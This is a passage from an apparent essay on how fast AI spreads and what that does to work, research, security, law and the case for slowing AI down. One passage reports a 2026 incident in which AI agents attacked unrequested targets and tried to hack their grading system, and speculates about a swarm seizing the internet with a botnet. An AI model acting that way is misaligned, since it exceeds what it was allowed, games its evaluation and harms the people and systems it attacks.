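People can also take decades to adopt a new technology, even when it is plainly better. Beck gives the example of hybrid maize in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*. The first company to sell the seed opened in 1926, but hybrids did not cover 90 per cent of the US Corn Belt until 1945.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar pattern. They call their view "AI as normal technology", meaning that AI will be important in the way electricity is. Their newsletter of the same name describes a long series of steps between a more capable model and its effects on society. Developers have to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step can happen only so fast, and a better model removes few of these limits. American air traffic control,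 for example, still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which requires them to use it in ways that matter. OpenAI can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan cited 2024 data showing that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since these figures were collected.

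Their argument about bottlenecks has held up better. They observe that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks AI does well, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or other outside constraints. In law, faster work may not help, because both sides can use AI to produce more documents.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most eager adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI system, but doctors can simply open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Such figures depend heavily on what people are asked. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors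 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

The reply also argues that progress can accelerate without society as a whole adopting AI. AI companies face little regulation and use their own newest models immediately, so the software loop could produce far more capable systems while everyone else is still adjusting. Those systems might then learn from much less data, which would reduce the need for slow experiments. They might also help persuade officials to cut red tape.

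This argument is convincing for AI research, where adoption is fast, but much less so for medicine. A doctor can ask a chatbot for advice today, but can't prescribe a drug that hasn't finished its trials. Learning from less data might reduce the number of experiments, but testing a year-long treatment would still take a year. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

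### From writing code to shipping it

Software needs no clinical trials or factories, so faster work should turn into finished products more quickly there than in other fields. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. With the full range of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, developers saved changes to their code 180 per cent more often, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software.

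Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, explain this with what they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up the middle layer, writing code, but people still have to decide what to build, test the result and take responsibility for it. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, so by Amdahl's law even instant coding would make them only 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. The 30 per cent rise in releases would be expected if coding had taken 23 per cent of their time and now took none.

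Narayanan and Kapoor think the outer layers will resist automation however good the models get, partly because society can choose to keep people accountable. But a company under pressure from competitors might choose differently. AI can already do some of the testing, and newer models have surpassed the tools that Demirer and colleagues studied.

They also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise. Developers can produce more software than before, but their customers have no more time to use it, a limit that better testing wouldn't remove.

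### Productivity statistics for 2026

If new technology were reaching the whole economy much faster, workers should be producing more per hour. American labour productivity outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is fast, but quarterly figures fluctuate, and statisticians had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

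The longer comparisons show a smaller change:

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |

Productivity growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, but it was no faster in the past year than its average since 2019, even though AI improved greatly over that year. Much of the pickup came too early for AI to explain. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reported in October 2025 that growth had already averaged about 2 per cent for two years, mostly in technology and related industries, and that it was probably premature to credit AI with all of it. Stanford HAI found measurable gains from AI on narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence of gains across the economy.

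Labour's share of output fell to 53 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, which does fit a story of machines replacing workers. A rising share for capital was one of the signs Nordhaus looked for, though it can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between firms. But in manufacturing, where robots would matter most, productivity grew at an annualised rate of just 0.3 per cent.

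## Effects of shorter gaps on people and institutions

Most new technology reaches people slowly, which gives them time to adjust. Mathematicians and software engineers have had less time than most, and their conferences, hiring committees and repair teams are already changing how they work. Whether institutions can keep up depends largely on whether AI speeds up their response as well as the changes themselves.

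### When it pays to wait

If tools improve fast enough, someone who starts a long job today can finish it later than someone who starts next year. In 1999 five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when this happens, in a half-joking paper that took them two days to write. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, imagined a calculation that would take N months on the best computer they could afford. If computers double in speed every D months, and the astronomers wait s months before buying one, then

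finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/D) months

The first month of waiting adds a month to the total but removes about N × ln 2 ÷ D months of computing. Waiting therefore pays if

N > D ÷ ln 2

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, astronomers with a calculation that would take more than 26 months can finish sooner by waiting for a faster computer. If speed doubles every four months, that threshold is 5.8 months. The best plan is to wait until the calculation would take exactly as long as the threshold, then start. For a calculation of just over 41 months, the astronomers should wait a year, buy a computer and compute for 26 months, which gets them the answer three months sooner than starting immediately.

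| Length of the job with today's tools | Best plan if speed doubles every 18 months | Best plan if speed doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Start now | Wait 4 months, finish after 10 |
| 3 years | Wait 8 months, finish after 34 | Wait 11 months, finish after 16 |
| 5 years | Wait 22 months, finish after 48 | Wait 14 months, finish after 19 |
| 10 years | Wait 40 months, finish after 66 | Wait 18 months, finish after 23 |

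The last column applies only if the job itself gets faster at that rate. METR's time horizon doubles about every four months, but it doesn't measure how fast AI works. If a project's speed doubled once a year instead, the threshold would be about 17 months.

Expensive equipment can become outdated soon after it is built. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the interiors of stars, describes a specialised parallel computer. Processors became four times as fast shortly after its builders finished it, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it. But building the old one wasn't a mistake, because it had already made a new method of analysis feasible.

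Waiting is also a bet that progress will continue. *Simulations* (2012) derives a similar formula but warns that Moore's Law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If progress stops just as someone delays a five-year job by 14 months, they will finish 14 months later than if they had started immediately.

The astronomers' rule applies to someone who buys one computer and keeps it. People usually rent AI models and can switch when a better one comes out. If they can carry their work over, starting now always beats waiting. With a four-month doubling time, someone who starts a five-year job today and always uses the newest tools finishes in 14 months, about when someone following the table would start.

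So the rule is mainly a warning about commitments that are hard to change, such as a supercomputer, a factory or a long course of training. Even then, waiting has drawbacks that the formula omits. People who wait miss what they would have learned by doing the work, and a company that waits may lose its customers to a rival. Universities may not be able to wait at all. Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Will We Judge?* that a company might delay hiring until it knows what AI will do, but an academic department tends to fill a post now because it may not have the post next year.

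Training is the hardest case. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, claims that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. Spending years on a doctorate can still be worthwhile, because it trains a mathematician as well as producing a thesis. Alpöge's long preparation, for example, helped him steer Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

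In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan argued that the right choice depends on what one expects from AI. Someone who thinks it will replace all present work within a few years might sensibly try to get rich before their skills lose value. Narayanan expects AI to amplify what people can do, which makes this the best time to build skills that complement it. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, still recommends working on problems that take about five years, according to Entrepreneur's *He Left Google After 27 Years* (2026). That advice is reasonable for anyone who can change tools along the way.

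### Checking and understanding

AI has made it possible to write a research paper without understanding it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, even with the new rules.

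STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes these rules as experiments. Each author may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their authors' names. STOC also requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The committee worries that people who generate a result with AI may be unable to answer basic questions about it, which would defeat much of the purpose of meeting.

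If every listed paper has a video, the videos total about 700 hours. The committee's 99 members could split the viewing at about seven hours each, which is manageable, and reviewers can concentrate on papers whose authors they doubt. But an author could read out an explanation written by AI, so a video is a weaker test than live questions.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 20,000 submissions for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The rise alone doesn't show that the extra papers are bad, because good researchers can also use AI to write more. The 2026 submissions give better evidence of a problem. Conferences recruit reviewers from among the authors, so more papers normally bring more reviewers. But ICLR found that about 20 per cent of these submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Even those that reached full review were accepted about half as often as other papers.

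ICLR now lets each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. This protects the supply of reviewers, but it is hard on a newcomer with two good papers.

AI can help with the checking too. Before its 2026 deadline, STOC offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini that looked for technical mistakes. For 2027 it also lets reviewers use language models, as long as they still judge the work themselves. These tools should make errors quicker to find. Lean can already check some very long proofs in a day.

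Human understanding may be harder to speed up. The mathematician Peter Scholze, quoted in *End of Civilization News*, considers such understanding the goal of mathematical research and says that ideas need years to grow. AI can explain a proof as often as a reader likes, which could shorten the work of learning it. But if Scholze is right, a field's theorems could accumulate much faster than people learn what to do with them.

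Hiring committees face the same problem when they count papers. In a statement quoted by Fortnow, a group of theory faculty recommends considering at most three of each candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. This limit would keep a committee's reading from growing as AI becomes able to write more. The group also recommends that departments test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for example by having them explain their work at a blackboard.

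Fortnow suggests that AI could interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about it. The other evidence is becoming less useful because AI now seems to write many recommendation letters, and candidates have a reason to misrepresent their use of AI if committees judge them by it.

Academic institutions aren't used to changing this quickly. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) tells senior colleagues to "snap out of it" and respond continuously, while giving junior mathematicians time to absorb the shock. Canonne (2026) agrees in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* that senior researchers owe their students a plan. STOC changed its rules between one conference and the next, which is fast for academia. But a yearly conference can test new rules only once a year, and by then the models will have improved.

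### Repairing what AI finds

AI finds software flaws much faster than organisations can safely repair them. Microsoft's monthly security release in November 2026 addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the previous year's total. One of its researchers attributed most of the increase to AI.

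One update can repair many flaws, so Microsoft's customers didn't necessarily have 20 times as much to install. But larger updates change more code, and each change could break something. A company that installs an update immediately risks an outage, but if it tests the update for two weeks first, attackers have that time to use a flaw that is now public.

Publishing a software patch can also help attackers. Google reported in November that some attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. The faster they can do this, the less time everyone else has to test the patch before installing it.

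A cluster of outages between 12 and 17 November made many people wonder whether this pressure had become too much. The Associated Press reported failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the NSA, among others (*Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. By one researcher's count, it was the worst run of technology outages since August 2013 (*Plan for more disruption, not less*, TechRadar, 2026).

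The known causes were mostly unrelated:

- In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a bug that struck when traffic rose sharply and fewer servers than usual were available.
- The Transportation Department blamed a new router, installed during work to replace copper lines with optical fibre, for overloading the air traffic control network.
- JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug.
- Apple reported a faulty internal update.
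- The NSA said its classified network had failed during routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed this to a patch that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP.

The government and the affected companies reported no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The NSA's outage is therefore the only one with a fairly direct connection to flaws that AI found. The others could still share an indirect cause. Observer's columnist, who advises technology executives but had no inside knowledge of the outages, thinks overwork contributed to some of them. The same employees often have to install security updates, finish older projects and deliver new AI products, and nobody tells them which comes first.

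So far AI seems to speed up attacks more than repairs. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI isn't quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Better AI could close that gap, but someone would still have to test each repair on an organisation's own equipment, which is often very old. The rush may be partly temporary. If most of the new reports concern flaws that had been in old code for years, the number of reports should fall once people have fixed those flaws, unless AI-written code adds new ones just as quickly.

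### The speed of job losses

The same number of lost jobs can do much more harm in two years than in ten. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, a tenth of whom leave each year for their own reasons, and AI removes the need for 40,000 of them. Over ten years, the occupation shrinks by about 5 per cent a year, and employers can avoid dismissals by replacing only half of those who leave. Over two years, only about 19,000 people leave for their own reasons, and employers dismiss the other 21,000.

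Those 21,000 people then look for work at nearly the same time. If similar occupations can take on only a few thousand extra people a year, the rest have to wait, take less familiar work or accept lower pay. Training colleges may also have too few places for all of them.

A slow decline also hurts people, but different ones. In the ten-year case, openings for newcomers drop by half from the start. Something like this may already be happening. Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* cites an August 2026 Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations. Weaker hiring explained most of the difference, though the researchers said the results were early and did not prove causation.

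Call centres provide some of the best current data. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found that worldwide employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show an annual decline. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. This comparison makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

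The fall is roughly 2 per cent a year, slow enough that ordinary departures could account for all of it. Even so, of the former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed occupation, only 10.8 per cent reached technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures can't separate the effect of the decline's speed from that of its size. But if most workers don't reach better jobs during a gradual decline, they are unlikely to do better in a sudden one, and the most recent quarter had the steepest fall yet.

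The decline isn't universal. Philippine contact centres and related businesses employed 1.62 million people in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and the industry expects 1.73 million in 2026, according to SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*. Punongbayan notes that such totals can hide jobs that AI replaced and jobs that companies would otherwise have added. In India, the largest IT firms added a net 17 employees in nine months, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*. Broader studies from June 2026 are more reassuring. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States, and the International Labour Organization found little large-scale displacement.

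AI might shorten retraining. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and less experienced workers gained the most. If AI helps beginners in other jobs as much, people could change occupation without years of study. But it may also lower the pay of experienced workers, because more people can do their work.

Retraining is also worthwhile only if the new job lasts long enough. A person who trains for two years for a job that lasts ten spends a sixth of those twelve years in training. If the job lasts only two years, the share rises to half. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) considers the extreme case, in which machines can do everything people can. Labour then loses its special status as the scarce input, and learning a new occupation doesn't help because machines can do that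 one too. A slower transition would still give people more time to arrange another source of income.

### Law and public decisions

Technology tends to change faster than the rules for it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a related problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

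Shorter gaps make the first half of the dilemma worse. If a harm takes three years to become visible and a legislature needs two more to respond, the law arrives five years after the technology. That is tolerable for a product that lasts 20 years, but a product that lasts one year will have had several successors by then. The second half could become easier, because people may depend less on a system they replace every year. That helps only if the replacements don't share the harmful feature. A law that targets the harm, whatever product causes it, would stay useful for longer.

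William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

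The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, nothing would turn out differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have the same decisions to make, with a tenth of the usual time to understand them.

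Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. This is one participant's judgement about one crisis, but it fits the thought experiment well, because the extra days gave the president's advisers time to think of a better option.

Some delays come from fixed procedures. The FDA must give at least 15 days' notice of advisory committee meetings. This may be one reason it held the meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results. If technology advanced ten times faster, 15 days would contain as much progress as 150 do now. Shortening the notice would be easy, but it exists to let people prepare objections, and they may still need the 15 days.

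Governments can also act very quickly, though not always well. In July 2026, thezvi complained in *AI #175* that officials had ordered an AI model offline with 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. The model was back a few weeks later. If this critic's account is right, correcting the decision took much longer than making it. A government without an agreed procedure may have to choose between acting before it understands a problem and acting too late.

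AI can help officials read evidence, compare options and draft rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI advisers to help significantly, and recommend removing unnecessary obstacles to using them in government before the advisers are needed. They still expect human thinking and institutional schedules to limit the pace. An AI adviser could draft a treaty in a minute, but the countries would still have to trust each other enough to sign it. They therefore want governments to start early on questions that are slow to settle, such as who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have.

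## Whether a faster pace is better

Strain on institutions is a reason to want slower progress, but people are dying now of diseases that later technology might cure. Several economists have tried to weigh the gains from speed against the risk of an irreversible disaster. Their answers range from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to accepting almost no risk of it. The choice became practical in September 2026, when the head of a leading AI company proposed that the industry slow down.

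### What a year's delay costs

Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he also gives a personal reason for speed. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, about a million more people would die for each year the treatments were delayed. Slowing AI research by a year might delay the treatments by less than a year, because trials and approval take up so much of the development time. Faster discovery also doesn't guarantee that patients get a cure. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure it since the mid-twentieth century.

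Faster growth could also end poverty sooner. A person living on $3 a day whose income grows by 2 per cent a year reaches $10 a day after 61 years. At 10 per cent a year, it takes less than 13 years. This assumes that poor people's incomes grow as fast as everyone else's, which is doubtful if AI lowers the value of their labour.

Faster progress can also make the world safer by bringing forward new vaccines or software that is much harder to attack. If people stopped inventing, they would still face nuclear weapons and epidemics but would gain no new protection from them.

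### What could go wrong

Engineers learned to make aircraft safe largely by investigating crashes. This works when society can survive each failure and has time to learn from it before the next system comes into use. A faster pace shortens that time, and a more powerful technology can make failures larger.

Amodei's example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This timeline is a guess, and defences would also improve in that time.

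Speed also makes a lead more valuable. Suppose one company stays six months ahead of its rivals on some measure of capability. Its level would be 1.4 times theirs if the measure doubles every year, and 64 times theirs if it doubles every month. A company or government with such an advantage might overpower everyone else, perhaps permanently. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner is particularly worried about authoritarian control if China reaches superintelligence first. Fear of concentrated power therefore leads some people to conclude that everyone should slow down, and others that their own side should hurry.

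### Weighing growth against extinction

The economist behind the Jones model has also studied how much risk faster growth would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a share g for each year that people run it, with a yearly chance δ (delta) that it kills everyone. What Americans pay to reduce their risk of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year is then worthwhile if

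g > 6 × δ

If g is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is worth 6 per cent of consumption, so people should run the AI. At a risk of 2 per cent the loss is 12 per cent, so they should never switch it on. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent. The extra consumption and the loss of life would both be permanent, so the length of the future does not affect the break-even risk.

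The factor of 6 rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At some point they should stop. How soon depends on risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, Jones finds:

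| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones made up the risks of 1 and 2 per cent for illustration, so the table can't be used to decide when to stop. But it shows that two people who agree completely about the danger can still disagree about the right pace. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide. In its model, very little extinction risk is acceptable when risk aversion is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

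Rich and poor people would also choose differently. With γ at 2, the factor of 6 becomes 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 for someone who consumes twice as much. For 10 per cent growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent, while the richer one would accept less than 0.8 per cent. No single pace could suit them both, because everyone would face the same risk of extinction.

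In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once, when they introduce the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking in several cases:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling, but longer lives change it a lot. Halving the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so a person's expected future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years, at the old death rate and 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years, at the new one. To gain that extra third, a person should accept up to a 25 per cent chance of dying,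 even without becoming any richer.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether people also live longer. If they don't, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as discounting disappears, because extinction would destroy so much. In one of Jones's examples with longer lives, the acceptable risk exceeds 90 per cent.

These results depend on treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction much worse. The model also compares using AI now with never using it. If ten years of safety research could remove most of the danger, people could wait and still have most of the benefits, so a high acceptable risk isn't a reason to take that risk immediately.

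### Whether standing still is safe

Jones's alternative to advanced AI is a world with ordinary growth and no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that is already dangerous. If each level of technology has its own yearly risk, faster progress lowers the total risk at each level by shortening the time spent there. A richer society will also give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve economists use for inequality and pollution.

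In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and more likely to survive.

The result is weaker for risks that come from the advances themselves, such as a laboratory accident during the first test of a new pathogen. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls these step hazards. State hazards, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons, instead build up for as long as a technology exists.

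Suppose existing technology has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe until better defences arrive in 50 years. Before then, people will also develop ten new technologies, each with a one-time risk of 1 per cent.

| Pace | Risk from existing technology | Risk from the ten new ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 22% | 10% | 30% |
| Twice as fast, with the same care | 12% | 10% | 20% |
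| Twice as fast, with 3% risk each | 12% | 26% | 35% |

Doubling the pace is safer here unless haste raises the risk of each new technology above about 2.2 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the 2024 version of their paper that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough, or if acceleration itself contributes enough to the danger. Many people think acceleration does contribute enough in the case of AI, because companies in a race have less time to test each model.

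Their argument also applies only to acceleration that affects all technologies equally. AI companies may be speeding up dangerous technologies more than protective ones, and the model gives no general reason to welcome that.

### Waiting to learn

Sometimes the best reason to go slowly is that people will soon know more. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied the case in which society learns about a technology's harms over time in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They found that gradual adoption is best. Jones notes that their argument for delay depends on some damage being irreversible.

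Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe but has a 20 per cent chance of doing permanent damage of 300. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 20 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300). A one-year trial in a small area reduces the benefit to 95 but shows whether the technology is safe, so the average value rises to 76 (0.8 × 95). If people could reverse the damage and lose only 10, immediate adoption would be worth 78 and they could skip the trial. A trial is useless if it can't reveal the harm, perhaps because a model behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do harm.

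The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered when to develop superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. Waiting is risky for them because most will eventually die of diseases or old age that superintelligence might cure. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the population.

A simplified version of the calculation assumes that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone still alive and would otherwise save them all. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about ten years, until the risk is about 7 per cent. If it removes only 3 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting even one year isn't quite worthwhile.

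Counting future generations favours a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay of a few years would make little difference to them. The calculation is also based on the risk falling with time, which may not happen if others continue while one country or company waits.

Bostrom's work also suggests that a pause late in development can be worth more than an early one. Gan explains that later research may be more productive, and that its findings have less time to become outdated. But a late pause can't undo harm that has already happened. Amodei similarly thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

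### The order of advances

The models above mostly treat technology as a single quantity that can grow faster or slower. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, to change the order in which they arrive.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 14, and that the risk of catastrophe in between is 2 per cent a year.

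| Change | Years without a defence | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8% |
| All technology advances twice as fast | 2 | 4% |
| The dangerous technology arrives 4 years sooner | 8 | 15% |
| The defence arrives 4 years sooner | 0 | 0% |
| The dangerous technology arrives 4 years later | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the pace of everything halves the risk, while changing the order so that the defence comes first removes it. The last two rows are equally safe, though people who want fast progress will prefer to speed up the defence. If transformative AI may arrive soon, several years of progress in the right order could be quite valuable, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

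In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply the idea to AI that automates its own research. They propose that governments decide in advance at what point such research becomes severely risky. Beyond that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Meanwhile, governments would help develop technology for resisting AI-driven disruption and verifying international agreements. The authors aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would be useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

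The main difficulty is telling protective technology from dangerous technology. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the defenders who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. A method for making models follow instructions more reliably makes them safer but also more useful, which brings in money for building stronger ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI safety researchers helped to develop, was one of the methods that made chatbots good enough to sell.

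The same problem affects a rule that Anthropic adopted in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which research falls into each category. Outside evaluators could check the decisions, but some projects would belong in both.

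When it is hard to tell whether research will mainly protect people or endanger them, controlling who gets the results and when can help. For example, a company could give a tool that finds software flaws to the software's maintainers some months before releasing it to anyone else. Protecting a model's weights from theft and building spare vaccine factories are much easier to classify, because they create little new danger. Differential development is probably more useful as a reason to fund such work than as a test that every research project must pass.

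### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In his September essay, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI's abilities without halting it. The Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in AI research worried him. He argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the chance of a serious failure. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

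The plan has three parts. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first part, which needs nobody else's cooperation.

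Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that several competitors supported the proposal, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would give the public more time to prepare but would not slow the research loop, because companies would still use their newest models internally.

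President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already disagreed with Amodei's general outlook in 2025, arguing that developing AI in the open is safer. Nvidia sells chips that a slowdown might make less valuable, though this doesn't show that Huang's argument is wrong.

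Other critics thought the proposal too weak. Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies can't be relied on to restrain themselves. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a limit on its speed hard to enforce.

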